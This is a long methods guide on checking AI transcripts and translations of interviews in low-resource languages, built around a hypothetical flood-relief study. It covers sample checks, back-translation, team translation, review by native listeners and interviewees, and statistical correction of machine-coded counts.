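A September 2026 study by Sehgal, Rai and colleagues shows what a much smaller check can achieve. It examined how community health workers in rural Rajasthan, India, talk to women about family planning. Twenty workers each took a phone call from an actor posing as a woman in need of advice, then gave an interview. The calls and interviews were in Hindi. The team compared several ways of transcribing and translating the recordings, including models from OpenAI and the Indian company Sarvam AI, and chose Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview for the quality of its output. The paper gives no scores for the comparison.

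One of the interviewers then reviewed the transcripts of two randomly selected interviews and two calls, and found no substantive problems. Taken alone, this is weak evidence. With four clean recordings, the exact formula gives a 95% upper limit of

$$1 - 0.05^{1/4} \approx 0.53$$

so up to about 53% of recordings could have been faulty. The formula assumes a large collection, and this one had only 40 recordings. Counting the possible samples of four directly gives a limit of 20 faulty recordings out of 40, which is hardly better.

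The calculation isn't evidence that half the transcripts were bad. Hindi has far more training data than most of the languages field teams worry about, and a tool that garbled nearly every recording would have been caught. But a check of four recordings can easily miss a fault that affects only some speakers, such as those with a particular dialect. The paper also doesn't state whether the interviewer listened before reading the transcripts.

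The team also did a stronger check, comparing every direct quotation in the paper with the Hindi audio. Because this covered all the quotations, the 53% limit doesn't apply to them, and readers can trust them as much as they trust the checkers' hearing and Hindi. Some of the findings depend on the exact wording. In one call, the actor asked twice whether it could be harmful to become pregnant again with a nine-month-old baby at home, and the health worker replied, "No, no, there is no harm." In her interview, the same worker correctly described the risks. Sehgal and colleagues treat this as a direct contradiction between what she knew and what she advised, but a single wrong "no" in the transcript could have created it.

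Checking the quotations doesn't verify the rest of the analysis, though. The researchers coded the full English transcripts line by line, and some of their findings are counts that depend on many passages the paper doesn't quote. For example, they report that all ten workers in one of the two call scenarios named at least one contraceptive method. The researchers also chose their quotations from the transcripts, so they couldn't have quoted anything that Gemini had left out.

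The flood team can check every quotation by ear quickly. Thirty quotations of fifteen seconds each come to seven and a half minutes of audio, which takes about two hours to transcribe and translate. The listener writes down each passage before seeing the printed English, then plays the sentences around it to confirm who is speaking and that nobody has cut words from the middle. The team should also count the corrections. If three of the thirty quotations are wrong, it has good reason to distrust the passages it didn't quote, and should enlarge the random sample before publishing anything.

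## What back-translation catches and what it misses

Few teams can pay bilingual listeners to check every English sentence against the recording. Back-translation is an older check that covers only the translation step. A second translator, who has not seen the original transcript, translates the English back into the interview language, and someone compares the result with that transcript. A missing "not" is usually obvious. Other translation errors disappear when the text is translated back, and speech recognition errors go unnoticed because they are already in the transcript.

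### A method made for questionnaires

*Back-Translation for Cross-Cultural Research* (Brislin, 1970) made the method widely known. Brislin worked with 94 students at the University of Guam who spoke English and one of ten other languages. For example, one student translated an English essay into Palauan, and another translated it back without seeing the original. A rater then compared the two English texts and wrote down every difference that might change the meaning.

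Coulthard (2013), in *Rethinking Back-Translation for the Cross-Cultural Adaptation of Health-Related Questionnaires*, describes these experiments in detail. Brislin also had bilingual raters compare the English directly with the Palauan or Chamorro. The raters found this very difficult and slow, and had trouble deciding what counted as an error. Much of back-translation's appeal for questionnaires is that comparing two texts in the same language is easier, and researchers who read only English can do it themselves.

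Interviews are translated in the opposite direction. The original is in the woman's language, so the back-translation is too, and the report writers can't read either text. The flood team needs a back-translator who has neither read the transcript nor heard the recording. It also needs a bilingual person to compare the back-translation with the transcript, check the source wherever the meaning differs, and work out which of the two translations is wrong. According to Lancaster University's *Back-translation*, a short definition of the method, researchers repeat the process until the meanings converge.

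A bilingual person could also skip back-translation and compare the English directly with the transcript. Back-translation saves that person time only if someone else first compares the back-translated text with the transcript. A speaker of the interview language who reads no English can do this and pass on only the sentences that differ.

Questionnaires also have the advantage that their original wording can be changed. Brislin reworded English questions that wouldn't translate well, which nobody can do with what the woman said in her interview.

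### Four sentences there and back

Suppose the flood interviews are in Swahili. The table follows four sentences to English and back.

| Swahili transcript | English translation | Swahili on return | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Hatukupata mbegu* (we did not get seed) | We got seed | *Tulipata mbegu* (we got seed) | Error caught |
| *Hakupata mbegu* (she did not get seed) | He did not get seed | *Hakupata mbegu* | Error missed |
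| *Binti yangu alikuwa mgonjwa* (my daughter was ill), which nobody said | My daughter was ill | *Binti yangu alikuwa mgonjwa* | Error missed |
| *Tulikaa kwa kaka yangu* (we stayed at my brother's) | We lived with my brother | *Tuliishi na kaka yangu* (we lived with my brother) | False alarm |

Back-translation works best on errors like the lost negation. Swahili marks "not" inside the verb, so *tulipata* in the back-translation looks quite different from *hatukupata* in the transcript. The checker goes back to the transcript, sees the negative verb and corrects the English.

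"He did not get seed" is a different matter. The woman is talking about a neighbour, who is also a woman, but Swahili verbs have the same form for "he" and "she". Let $T$ be the translation into English and $B$ the translation back. The checker compares the original sentence $s$ with $B(T(s))$, and an error stays hidden whenever the right and the wrong English return as the same sentence:

$$B(\text{She did not get seed}) = B(\text{He did not get seed}) = \textit{Hakupata mbegu}$$

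A more careful back-translator wouldn't help, because the Swahili is correct. The same problem occurs wherever English requires a detail that the other language doesn't specify. *SemMT* (2020), a method for testing translation software, notes that Chinese and Japanese nouns are the same in the singular and the plural. If the speaker meant three sick children and the English translation has one, back-translation can easily hide the mistake.

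When English lacks a distinction, whether back-translation catches the loss depends partly on luck. If the woman's language has separate words for a "we" that includes the listener and one that doesn't, the back-translator has to choose between them. The loss shows only if the back-translator picks the wrong word.

Brislin built a similar problem into one test, though the translation was from English into Palauan, the direction used for a questionnaire. Palauan has one word for both blue and green, and students had to translate instructions for making a picture out of blue and green paper. Raters found no errors of meaning in the English back-translation. The translators may have added a description to tell the colours apart, or the back-translator may have guessed, and the English could look the same either way.

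The recogniser invented the sentence about the sick daughter. Back-translation misses it because both translations are accurate and the checker compares the back-translation with the transcript, which already contains the invented sentence. If the recogniser had dropped the "not" before translation, the check would miss that error too. To catch either error, the checker has to compare the back-translation with the recording. This may be the only option after direct speech translation, because there may be no transcript.

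The last sentence is translated soundly, but its back-translation uses different words. The University of North Dakota's *Back-Translation Guidelines* tell translators to aim for the same concept rather than the same wording, so a checker who flags every changed word will waste a lot of time. Software can also mistake rewording for error. *Revisiting Round-Trip Translation for Quality Estimation* (2020) points out that BLEU, a common score based on matching words, penalises paraphrases, and proposes comparing meanings instead.

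Brislin gave three reasons why a back-translation that matches the original can mislead. Both translators may follow the same convention, such as always pairing *amigo* with "friend", even where the two words don't mean quite the same thing. The back-translator may work out what a bad translation was meant to say. Or the translation may keep the grammar of the original, which makes it easy to translate back but of little use to readers. Dept, in *Why back translation is inadequate to assess quality in translated surveys*, writes that people often forget these warnings. Dept co-founded cApStAn, a translation-checking company with a commercial interest in more elaborate methods.

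### When a model makes the return trip

If people back-translate as slowly as they translated the Hausa and Kanuri recordings, the flood project would need 800 hours of work, or about five months for one person. A model can do it in a small fraction of that time.

Back-translation is also cheap. In *M-GATE*, Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026) had models translate English sentences into 29 languages and back. The most expensive configuration cost about $141 for at least 1,450 round trips, or less than ten cents each. At ten cents a segment, back-translating the whole flood project would cost $3,600.

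The main danger is using the same model in both directions. Gemini repeatedly translated the Fulfulde word for "fever" as "frog". If a model makes the same mistake in reverse, it will translate "frog" back into the Fulfulde word for fever, and the back-translation will match the original. A person who knows Fulfulde would write the word for frog, which would expose the error. The back-translation should at least be a separate request, as it was in *M-GATE*, because a model that still has the original in its conversation can copy it.

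A model may also repair an error in the translation as it back-translates, without marking the change. Suppose the English drops a "not" and reads "We got seed, so we had nothing to plant." The model could restore the "not" so that the sentence makes sense, and the checker would see a perfect match with the original.

In *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026) sent 60 difficult passages, containing idioms, ambiguous words and shifts of tone, through several languages and back to English. When a translation along the way was awkward or too literal, the stronger models often kept the awkwardness instead of correcting it, apparently because they were told to translate faithfully. This is some evidence that strong models leave translation problems visible in a back-translation, but it comes from reading examples, without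 a count, and concerns clumsy wording. Models may be more likely to correct a false statement that contradicts the next clause.

In a low-resource language, the back-translation may be worse than the translation into English. Models generally translate into English better than out of it, and three commercial models produced Fongbe that was close to useless. A checker can learn almost nothing about the English from a back-translation that bad. Li and colleagues found translations into Kikuyu and Wolof particularly poor, and they left GPT-4o out of the tests for Ewe and Wolof because it declined to translate more than half the time. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may well do better, but a team should still have a speaker of the language read twenty back-translated sentences before ordering 36,000 of them.

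Using a different model for the back-translation is an easy improvement, because it may not share the first model's wrong pairings. It could still share some of them, since developers train their models on much of the same text, and it may write the low-resource language just as badly. A human back-translator is less likely to have learned that "frog" means fever, can write the language properly, and can leave a note where the English makes no sense. But people, like models, repair bad text, so the team should tell the back-translator to render nonsense as nonsense. Neither option can recover the neighbour's sex or remove the invented daughter.

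### How well it works on questionnaires

Back-translation is used far more often than it is tested. By 2011, Google Scholar listed 1,765 publications that cited Brislin's article. Ozolins, Hale and colleagues report in *Translation and back-translation methodology in health research* that health researchers often adopt the method uncritically and fail to document how they used it.

Behr (2017), in *Assessing the use of back translation*, tested back-translation on the 2012 European Quality of Life Survey. The survey's organisers had already compared the original questionnaire with the back-translations and recorded the apparent flaws. Behr had additional people make the same comparison, and they did not consistently find the same flaws. Behr then had native speakers check the translations themselves. Back-translation had uncovered some real problems, but it had also raised quite a few false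 alarms and missed many other problems.

Some invented figures show what such results mean for a sentence that passes. Suppose 50 of 1,000 English sentences are wrong, and back-translation reveals 30 of them. Suppose it also flags a fifth of the 950 sound sentences, which is 190. The checker then has 220 sentences to look up, and only 14% of them are really wrong. Among the 780 that pass, the share of wrong sentences is

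$$\frac{50 - 30}{780} \approx 2.6\%$$

compared with 5% before the check. That is an improvement, but hardly a guarantee. The flood team can replace the invented rates with its own by back-translating the machine English from its pilot and counting how many of the known errors come to light.

Coulthard wants to abandon back-translation. In a demonstration for Coulthard's thesis, two expert translators each drafted a translation of a health questionnaire and then agreed on a common version. A back-translation of one preliminary draft revealed no new problems and missed many that the translators had already discussed. The demonstration used only one questionnaire and two translators, and the thesis argues against back-translation throughout.

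A second demonstration, with a simpler procedure, produced an unacceptable translation because one of the translators was not competent enough. Coulthard concludes that competent experts are essential. The failure also gives the flood team a reason to keep some kind of check. Coulthard argues that Brislin developed back-translation for amateurs and that it mostly detects a poor command of the language, which is what a team has to worry about when a model translates from Dinka.

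### Round trips as a test of translation software

People who can't read a language often test translation software by translating a sentence into that language and back. Somers (2005), in *Round-Trip Translation*, examined whether this works. Five free online systems translated four texts of about 100 sentences each, between English and French or German, and then translated the results back. Somers scored each translation against a human translation, and each back-translation against the original text.

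The correlation between the scores for the translations and the scores for the return translations was −0.04 with BLEU, which is practically no relationship. With another word-matching score it was 0.61, which Somers still considered far too low to be useful. For two of the texts, the system with the best translation came fourth or fifth on the return.

The back-translations often scored better than the translations, especially when the translations were poor. When these old systems could not analyse a sentence, they translated it word for word, and much the same words came back. One system turned "tit for tat" into the meaningless Portuguese *melharuco para o tat*, and then back into a perfect "tit for tat". But "Select this link to look at our home page" became quite acceptable Italian and came back as "Selections this connection in order to watch our Home Page." Somers acknowledged that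 matching words raise both scores even in a scrambled sentence, and that human ratings might give a different result.

Later researchers have been more positive. Skorobogat and colleagues blame the old failures on copying, as with the untranslated "tat", and argue that modern systems no longer do this. They compared six configurations of three open language models by sending English texts through seven languages and back, then having a model judge how much of the meaning survived. Their ranking correlated at 0.94 with ratings from LMArena, a website where people vote for the answer they prefer.

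Six configurations is a small sample, and all seven languages, which include French and Japanese, have plenty of training data. The result also concerns whole models, and a round trip can show which of two models is better on average without reliably showing whether one sentence about seed is right.

Their main test was harder. It passed each of 200 texts through four languages before translating it back into English. On the route through Swahili, Arabic, Hausa and Amharic, Gemini 3 Flash returned 78.5% of the texts in acceptable condition, but 16 of the 22 configurations returned less than 10%. Errors accumulate over four languages, so a round trip through just one would do less damage. Informal text fared worst. Across all the routes, the average configuration returned 31% of it in acceptable condition, compared with 53% of all texts, which is discouraging for anyone working with spoken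 interviews.

*M-GATE* used one language at a time. On its 50 hardest sentences, the models averaged 0.88 through German, 0.30 through Quechua and 0.29 through Fijian, where 1 would mean that all the meaning survived. The best recent models reached about 0.74 for the low-resource languages as a group. Burkert and colleagues found that the models were particularly likely to lose information about who did what. For example, "She dismissed his concerns" might return as "the concerns were dismissed". In the flood interviews, the same loss would hide the fact that a complaint was about the committee.

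Three professional linguists also scored 300 of the round trips, and their average scores correlated at 0.78 with those of the judge models. But they saw only the English original and the English back-translation, never the translation in between. The agreement therefore shows that models can compare two English texts much as people do, but not that a good back-translation comes from a good translation. Burkert and colleagues acknowledge that errors in the two directions can cancel out. Their test also can't show which direction failed.

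Both of these tests start and end in English because models judge English well. An interview starts and ends in the woman's language, where a model's judgement is much less reliable. Another part of *M-GATE* tested whether models could tell if sentences in 30 languages were grammatical. The best two were right about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and models accepted bad sentences more often than they rejected good ones. Linguists had chosen the sentences to trick models, so ordinary mistakes are easier to spot. Even so, the flood team should have a person, not a model, compare the Swahili versions.

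### Two translators and a meeting

The European Social Survey, which asks people in about thirty countries the same questions, relies on team translation instead. Its procedure is called TRAPD, for translation, review, adjudication, pretesting and documentation. Two translators work independently from the same original, then go through both versions line by line with a reviewer. An adjudicator settles what they can't agree on, and the team tries out the questionnaire on a small group. *Documenting Survey Translation* (2020) recommends keeping the instructions, the method and the intermediate versions, with comments on problems and changes.

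Most of this also applies to interviews, apart from the pretest. If two people independently translate the passage about the neighbour from the recording, and one writes "he" and the other "she", even a reader with no Swahili can see the disagreement. The team can then ask the interviewer who the neighbour was, a question back-translation could not have raised. The translators will also notice that nobody in the recording mentions a sick daughter. They may still both write "he" out of habit, so the reviewer should look for places where English required them to choose, even if their versions agree.

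Two versions will also differ in harmless ways, such as "stayed with" and "lived with". The team can resolve these differences immediately by checking the source, without first having to find out whether a back-translator caused them.

The methods can be combined. The University of California, San Francisco (UCSF, 2010) summarises a procedure for health questionnaires in which the team merges at least two independent translations, has the result back-translated, and submits everything to an expert committee before a pretest. That is a lot of work for one document. In Brislin's project, translating a 33-item questionnaire into Chamorro took more than 200 hours, six translators and three rounds of back-translation.

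Such effort can be worthwhile for the flood team's own questionnaire, because all 200 households hear the same questions and one bad translation would affect every interview. Two full translations of the interviews would take about 1,600 hours, which is more than the team can manage. Translating the report's thirty quotations twice is feasible, since a second translator would need only about an hour, plus the meeting. It would also be worth doing this for the answers behind the main finding.

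For everything else, back-translation by a second model is a reasonable way to choose which sentences to check first, provided the pilot shows that the model writes the language well and that back-translation finds a useful share of known errors. Human back-translation makes most sense when the team has many speakers who read their own language but not English, and very few who read both. If the team has only one bilingual person and a few days, that person should spend that time comparing the English directly with the recordings.

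## Review by speakers of the language and by the people interviewed

A bilingual person who compares the English translation with the recording can restore a missing "not". But a reviewer from the capital may not know that "we will see" is a polite refusal in the flood villages. The team can ask other speakers of the language, people in the community and the interviewees themselves for help. Taking a transcript or finding back to the person interviewed is called member checking.

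### Who can find which errors

| Who reviews | What they judge | What they can find | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speakers of the language | Whether the text matches the recording | Invented text, mishearings, lost negations, dialect words | Local names, allusions to local events |
| People from the community | Whether an interpretation makes sense | Misread customs, euphemisms, irony, polite refusals | A wrong word in one interview |
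| The interviewee | Whether the text gives their own words and meaning | Names, dates, whom "he" or "she" refers to | Small errors in a long transcript |

Euphemisms are hard to catch because a literal translation can be correct word for word and still miss the meaning. For *ART adherence care strategies among adolescents living with HIV* (Hagan, Dzramado and colleagues, 2026), 24 Ghanaian teenagers with HIV talked about their treatment in Asante Twi. One bilingual person transcribed the discussions and another translated them. A third compared the English with the recordings, looking especially for idioms, euphemisms for HIV and its medicines, and words that carry stigma.

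Readers can also miss irony even when the transcript and translation are accurate. Suppose the woman laughs and says, "The committee looked after us very well." An analyst who reads only the English will count that as praise. Someone listening to the recording hears the laugh, and a neighbour may know what the committee did, but only the woman can confirm what she meant.

Community members can review findings even if they weren't interviewed. For *Conocimientos de la hipertensión*, a study of beliefs about high blood pressure in the Dominican Republic, researchers took their themes back to ten interviewees and five members of a community health council. The council members cleared up misunderstandings and explained local expressions. Such reviewers are much less useful for finding transcription errors. Villagers who are told that most households got no seed may agree because it is true, even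 though the woman's transcript has the opposite.

### Why reviewers should listen

Many people who speak a language fluently rarely read or write it. In Diarra and colleagues' classification of mainly spoken languages by literacy, Swahili and Hausa have many readers. Bambara, Wolof, Lingala and Oromo have a fairly stable spelling but few fluent readers, and most other African languages with a writing system have almost none. *Qualitative evidence of crimes against humanity* describes the language its Rohingya interviewers worked in as having no written form, so the recordings were translated directly into English.

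In the Hausa and Fongbe translation test, Adjovi and colleagues asked the people they recruited as raters to score their own language skills from 1 to 5. The Fongbe speakers averaged 4.6 for speaking and 4.7 for listening, but 3.0 for reading and 2.0 for writing. Fongbe spelling marks tone, and one syllable can mean "harvest", "build" or "neck" depending on its tone. A weak reader could easily overlook a wrong tone mark in a transcript but would hear the difference in speech.

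*SAFARI* (Verma, Ammah and colleagues, 2026) shows how this affects data collection. The project collected stereotypes from 410 people in Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa to test whether AI models repeat them. Moderators interviewed people by phone in the interviewee's preferred language, but often couldn't write it well, and standard keyboards lacked some of the letters. Except in Swahili, they wrote the answers in English, and professional linguists translated them back.

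The Igbo text in the dataset is therefore a translation of a moderator's English, and may differ from what the participant said. A reviewer who compared the two texts could find that they match perfectly even if both differ from the participant's words. The moderators noticed that stereotypes often became less offensive in English, and translating the English back into Igbo can't reliably restore their original force.

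Interviewees can also check a recording by listening to it. For *Social and Cultural Factors Affecting Maternal Health in Rural Gambia*, people willing to stay after a group discussion heard the recording and said whether they agreed with it. This works for people who can't read, but it was done before the discussion was transcribed, so it couldn't reveal transcription errors. To find those, the team has to play the recording and then read the transcript aloud. The person reading has to be careful, because a fluent speaker may correct a wrong tone or a missing word without noticing.

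### Translating from the recording, with notes

Brewer and Scandlyn (2022), in *Engaging diverse community members to enhance analysis and interpretation*, describe a study of how 23 young refugees from Burma, Bhutan, Iraq, Syria and Somalia used primary care in Denver. Four research assistants from the refugee communities conducted the interviews. Each then listened to their own recordings, usually at half speed or slower, and typed an English translation without writing a transcript in the interview language.

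The assistants had first tried speaking the English aloud to dictation software, but gave up because the software made too many errors, especially with their accents. They typed it instead, adding marked notes about gestures, customs and phrases with two possible meanings. The notes showed that interviewees from all five countries used "clinic" and "hospital" interchangeably. Without the notes, an analyst could have counted visits to a family doctor as hospital visits.

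Brewer and Scandlyn report that the method took days instead of the weeks that professional services can need, and gave them richer data. They didn't compare its accuracy with ordinary transcription's. Each community also had only one assistant, so nobody could check that person's translations or blind spots. In an Australian study of Afghan families, *How do Australian maternity and early childhood health services identify and respond*, community researchers also translated straight into English, but they addressed this problem by checking one another's transcripts against the recordings.

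### Groups that discuss the translation

A group can find problems that a single expert overlooks. Thoma, Andreolli and colleagues (2026), in *Language(s) and Translanguaging in Interpretation Groups*, recorded five sessions in which their own team of five analysed material from schools in Italy and Austria. aTrain, which they used on recordings, usually turned German dialect into standard German. The translation program DeepL, which they used on field notes, tended to translate only one language in a mixed text and leave the rest.

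In one session, a member who knew little Italian asked why the AI had translated *figlio*, a masculine word, as "child". In discussion, the group distinguished *figlio*, somebody's child or son, from *bambino*, a child in general. In another session, the AI had translated the Moroccan Arabic phrase *bnt bladi*, literally "daughter of my country", as "countrywoman". A member who spoke Syrian Arabic objected that this lost the phrase's warmth and sense of family. Neither member was fluent in the language or dialect being translated, so it helps to include people who will ask about things that native speakers take for granted.

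The five sessions lasted 12 hours and 40 minutes in total, or about 63 hours of staff time if all five members attended throughout. Thoma and colleagues analyse selected exchanges and don't count the translation errors they found. The flood team could make time to discuss its thirty quotations and any disputed passages this way, but not 100 hours of interviews.

### Ratings from a translators' community

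Ratings are a quicker way to use many reviewers. CLEAR Global asked members of its Translators without Borders community to rate sentences that language models had written from scratch, 1,200 in each of ten African languages. Over two rounds, the reviewers rated them for readability, grammar, use of real words, notable errors and accuracy. Including two more languages from a smaller test, eight of the twelve reached the project's minimum average readability score of 5 out of 7.

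Raters often disagree, as they did over the Kanuri sentences that were really Hausa, so CLEAR Global recommends using several raters for each language and staying in close contact with them. Ratings can help a team choose a tool, but reviewers of interviews need to mark individual errors, because a readability score of 5 doesn't show which word is wrong and an invented sentence can be very readable.

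### A procedure for the flood interviews

The team could recruit a woman and a man for each of the two main dialects. They should come from outside the villages in the study and have no ties to the relief committee. Women should listen to the women's interviews, particularly any about violence. A paid trial on ten minutes of pilot audio would test whether candidates understand the dialect and can explain a passage clearly. Requiring a university degree or good spelling would exclude many of the best listeners.

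As in the sample check, each reviewer first listens to the audio and says aloud what the speaker means, while a bilingual colleague takes notes. The colleague then reads out the transcript and explains what the English translation means. The reviewer stops at any difference, and the colleague records the time in the audio, the kind of error, the suggested wording and how sure the reviewer is. Explanations go in marked notes, as in Denver, so that nobody mistakes them for the speaker's words.

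Reviewers may still defer to fluent text, especially if they think the AI or the research team knows better. Asking them about facts is safer than asking whether a translation is good. In *Generative AI translations in high-stakes emergency messaging*, Ayvazyan, Hao and Pym (2026) tested whether readers understood earthquake instructions that ChatGPT had translated into Chinese and Spanish. Translation students read only the translation and said what they would do. The English warned people not to shelter in most doorways, but only 44% of those who read the Spanish version understood this. Others thought it meant not opening a door or not walking through one.

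Readers could still understand some awkward wording. The Chinese word used for "cover" is more often used for covering fire, but 94% of readers understood it correctly. The researchers had kept the most doubtful phrases for the test, so these figures are not error rates for whole translations. The flood team can adapt the test by putting the same questions, such as who planted late and whether the committee gave seed, to someone who has read the English translation and someone who has heard only the recording. Different answers reveal a problem without anyone having to criticise the text.

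When reviewers disagree about the words, they listen to the recording again together. Hagan and colleagues settled such disputes by discussion and treated the recording as the final authority. But the recording can't settle every dispute about meaning, and a majority vote could overrule the only person who knows the dialect. The team should ask the interviewer or, if it is safe, the interviewee. If the question stays open, the team keeps both readings in the file, with the name or code of the person who proposed each.

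Payment should cover training, listening and meetings. For *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, eight linguists in Rwanda listened to 5,609 recorded vignettes and corrected the machine transcripts, at about $1.13 per vignette, or roughly $6,300 in total. Supervisors rechecked a random 10% of each linguist's work, which is important because payment per item rewards haste. Paying per error found would reward false alarms. An hourly rate with the same recheck is safer for interviews, since a noisy segment can take ten times as long as a clear one.

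### What interviewees change

Asking interviewees to check their own transcripts (member checking) has a modest measured effect, even though nobody knows better what they meant. For *Interviewee Transcript Review*, Hagens, Dobrow and Chafe (2009) interviewed 51 senior people in Canadian health care. A professional transcribed the recordings, a researcher corrected the transcripts against the audio, and the team emailed them to the interviewees. Twenty-two replied, and 16 of those made changes.

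| Change | Number |
|---|---|
| Transcription errors corrected | 39 |
| Forgotten details added | 11 |
| Details corrected that the interviewee had misstated | 6 |
| Wording or grammar improved | 204 |
| Statements removed | 39 |
| New statements added | 43 |

Only 39 of the 342 changes corrected the transcript. The researcher had already found the vast majority of errors by listening to the audio. Some interviewees admitted they hadn't read their transcripts carefully because they were so long. Hagens and colleagues conclude that a researcher should check the transcript against the audio and then ask interviewees specific questions, such as how to spell a name.

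Other studies found few corrections as well. In *Digital Health Needs of Women With Postpartum Depression*, seven of 31 participants reviewed their transcripts and four made minor corrections, none of which affected the analysis. In *The psychological process and support needs of HIV-positive individuals*, all 15 interviewees received printed transcripts, and three made minor clarifications. These transcripts were probably better than AI transcripts of a low-resource language, in which interviewees might find more errors. Interviewees would also have more text to correct, and many couldn't read the transcripts.

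A lack of corrections doesn't prove accuracy. In *A qualitative investigation of the impact of nature walking*, a study of older Korean immigrants, every participant rated the themes "satisfactory", and the researchers took this as confirmation. In *‘If You Don't Speak Up, It Will Eat You Up’*, a study of speaking up in hospitals, none of the 17 participants requested changes to the summaries, but the researchers did not assume that they agreed. The same caution makes sense in the flood villages, where people may not want to contradict visitors who might bring aid. The team can ask the woman to tell the story of the seed again instead of asking her whether the transcript is right.

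Interviewees may also want to change what they said. Seven of the Canadians removed statements, and two of them removed particularly important or controversial ones. The study's ethics rules required the researchers to leave these out of the analysis. People have good reason to withdraw remarks that could hurt them, but if everyone who criticised the committee does so, the findings will look too favourable. The team should honour withdrawals, count them, and store later additions separately from the original answer. In the HIV study, two researchers had to agree that a change was a clarification and not new information before it was accepted.

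### Who speaks for the community

Some researchers object to requiring member checking. *Optimizing qualitative methods in implementation research* argues that participants are often poorly prepared to judge results that combine many anonymous interviews. For example, a woman who was interviewed knows whether she received seed, but she can't confirm a percentage for 200 households.

Concrete questions help people review findings. For *A methodological assessment and reflection on member checking* (Rakowski, Cao Tien and colleagues, 2026), researchers took findings about illegal activity around a Vietnamese national park back to 88 people. In the villages, women and men met separately in homes and community centres, without park staff, and used pictures to rank the pressures on their lives. They received a small payment. Their ranking differed from the one the researchers had drawn from earlier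 interviews, some of which officials had attended.

Rakowski and colleagues think the safer setting explains the difference. They may be right, but 47 of the 72 villagers hadn't taken part before, so some of the change could come from asking different people. Village heads had chosen the participants, and people less fluent in Vietnamese found the sessions harder. The flood team shouldn't let the committee choose the reviewers, and should run separate meetings for displaced households and for speakers of the smaller dialect. If the groups disagree, the report can give both views.

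### Confidentiality and cost

The reviewers who know a village best are also the most likely to recognise a voice. Removing names doesn't solve this, because a woman's story about a brother's house and a job in town may still identify her. Teams should ask respondents in advance whether local reviewers may hear their recordings, and let them rule out particular people. Reviewers use headphones and the team's own devices, and sign a confidentiality agreement. Community meetings cover only general findings, never individual recordings or quotations.

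Returning a transcript also carries risks. The researchers in the HIV study used sealed envelopes, but an envelope can attract attention at home, and someone who can't read may have to ask a relative for help. A private conversation is usually safer. Brewer and Scandlyn had collected no identifying information, which protected the refugees but meant they could not be contacted again. A team that plans member checking has to decide before fieldwork whether it can store contact details safely.

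Time limits how much of this review a team can do. The Vietnamese sessions lasted about 13 hours in total but took up about 107 hours of participants' time, not counting travel and preparation. If each return visit in the flood region took half a day, seeing all 200 households would take 100 working days, while seeing only the 30 people quoted in the report would take 15. The team could visit those 30, along with anyone whose answer is still unclear after the reviewers have listened to the recording.

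### How many AI errors review finds

No published trial seems to have measured how many AI errors these reviewers find in interviews. *Improving Social Interactions Among Adult Carers of Children with Disabilities* used Whisper and DeepL on interviews in Urdu, and a native speaker reviewed the English and corrected "a few minor translation errors". The Mongolian study of *WHO guidelines on physical activity, sedentary behaviour, and sleep* also relied on a single reviewer, a bilingual author. With only one reviewer, nobody can tell how many errors remained.

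The flood team can make its own estimate by testing new reviewers on the pilot, where it already knows the AI's errors. If they find 16 of 20 serious errors, their recall is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 56% to 94%.

In the main study, two reviewers can check the same segments separately. Suppose one finds 12 serious errors, the other finds 10, and eight are on both lists. The second reviewer found eight of the first one's 12 errors, or two-thirds. If they also found two-thirds of all the errors, the total $N$ is

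$$N = \frac{12 \times 10}{8} = 15$$

Together the two reviewers found 14 errors, so they probably missed about one. This estimate assumes that the reviewers miss different errors. If they both miss the same error because the sentence reads fluently, the true number is higher.

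## Correcting the results and reporting the checks

Once reviewers confirm an error, the team has to correct the passage and find out which results depended on it. Suppose a listener hears the woman say a "not" that is missing from the transcript. The team restores it in the source-language transcript, translates and codes the passage again, and updates every count and quotation that used it. If the team corrected only the English, the error would come back the next time someone translated the transcript.

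### Looking beyond one passage

An error found in one passage may also occur in others. If a translation model writes "frog" for "fever", a search for "frog" will find most of the affected passages. A missing "not" can't be found by searching, so the listener plays more segments from the same speaker, phone and question. Rechecking only the answers that surprise the team can bias the results. If the team expects most households to have received nothing and replays only the answers coded "received seed", it will find those where the model dropped a "not" but miss those where it added one. The count of households that received seed will then fall towards what the team expected.

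If the random sample shows that a tool fails the pilot's standards for a whole dialect, the team should run another tool on that dialect or have people transcribe it. Correcting single passages would leave most of the errors in place, because listeners have heard only a few of the faulty passages. The team can score the new tool against the listeners' transcripts, but if it tries several tools and keeps the best, that tool's score will overstate its accuracy. The team should then check the chosen tool on a fresh sample.

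How much certainty a passage needs depends on what the report uses it for.

| Use of the passage | After a confirmed error | When the words stay unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Printed quotation | Correct it and check that it still supports the point | Choose another quotation |
| Only evidence for a claim | Correct it, and withdraw the claim if the support has gone | Withdraw the claim |
| One of many in a count | Correct the total from a random sample | Count it as unclear and give a range |
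| Decision about one household, such as a referral | Correct it at once and tell whoever acted on it | Ask the household |
| Background | Correct it on file | Mark it as unclear |

Suppose 57 of the 200 households say they got no seed, 133 say they got some, and ten answers are unclear. Leaving out the ten unclear answers puts the share that got no seed at 30%. But the true share could be from 28.5%, if all ten households got seed, to 33.5%, if none did, so the report should give that range.

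If the team has already published a wrong figure, its correction should give the old figure, the new one and the cause.

### A false gap between two groups

Listeners can play the answer about seed in all 200 interviews, but larger surveys need another method. Suppose the team returns to interview 1,200 settled and 1,200 displaced households, and a language model codes which households got no seed. The true share is 30% in both groups. As in the earlier example, the model identifies 90% of the cases among settled households but only 60% among displaced ones, so the coded shares are 27% and 18%. An ordinary confidence interval would put the gap between about 6 and 12 percentage points, although the true gap is zero.

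To correct the results, people code 200 randomly chosen households from each group without seeing the model's codes. The table shows the result for a typical sample.

| | Settled | Displaced |
|---|---|---|
| Model's share in the other 1,000 households | 27% | 18% |
| Cases that people find among the 200 | 60 | 60 |
| Cases among these that the model missed | 6 | 24 |
| Correction | 6/200 = 3 points | 24/200 = 12 points |
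| Corrected share, with 95% range | 30% ± 3.6 | 30% ± 5.1 |
| Share from the 200 hand codes alone | 30% ± 6.4 | 30% ± 6.4 |

The corrected gap is zero, give or take 6.3 points. This range is wider than the one for the false gap, but narrower than the 9.0 points either way from hand codes alone. The ranges allow for the fact that a real sample might contain 19 or 30 missed cases instead of 24.

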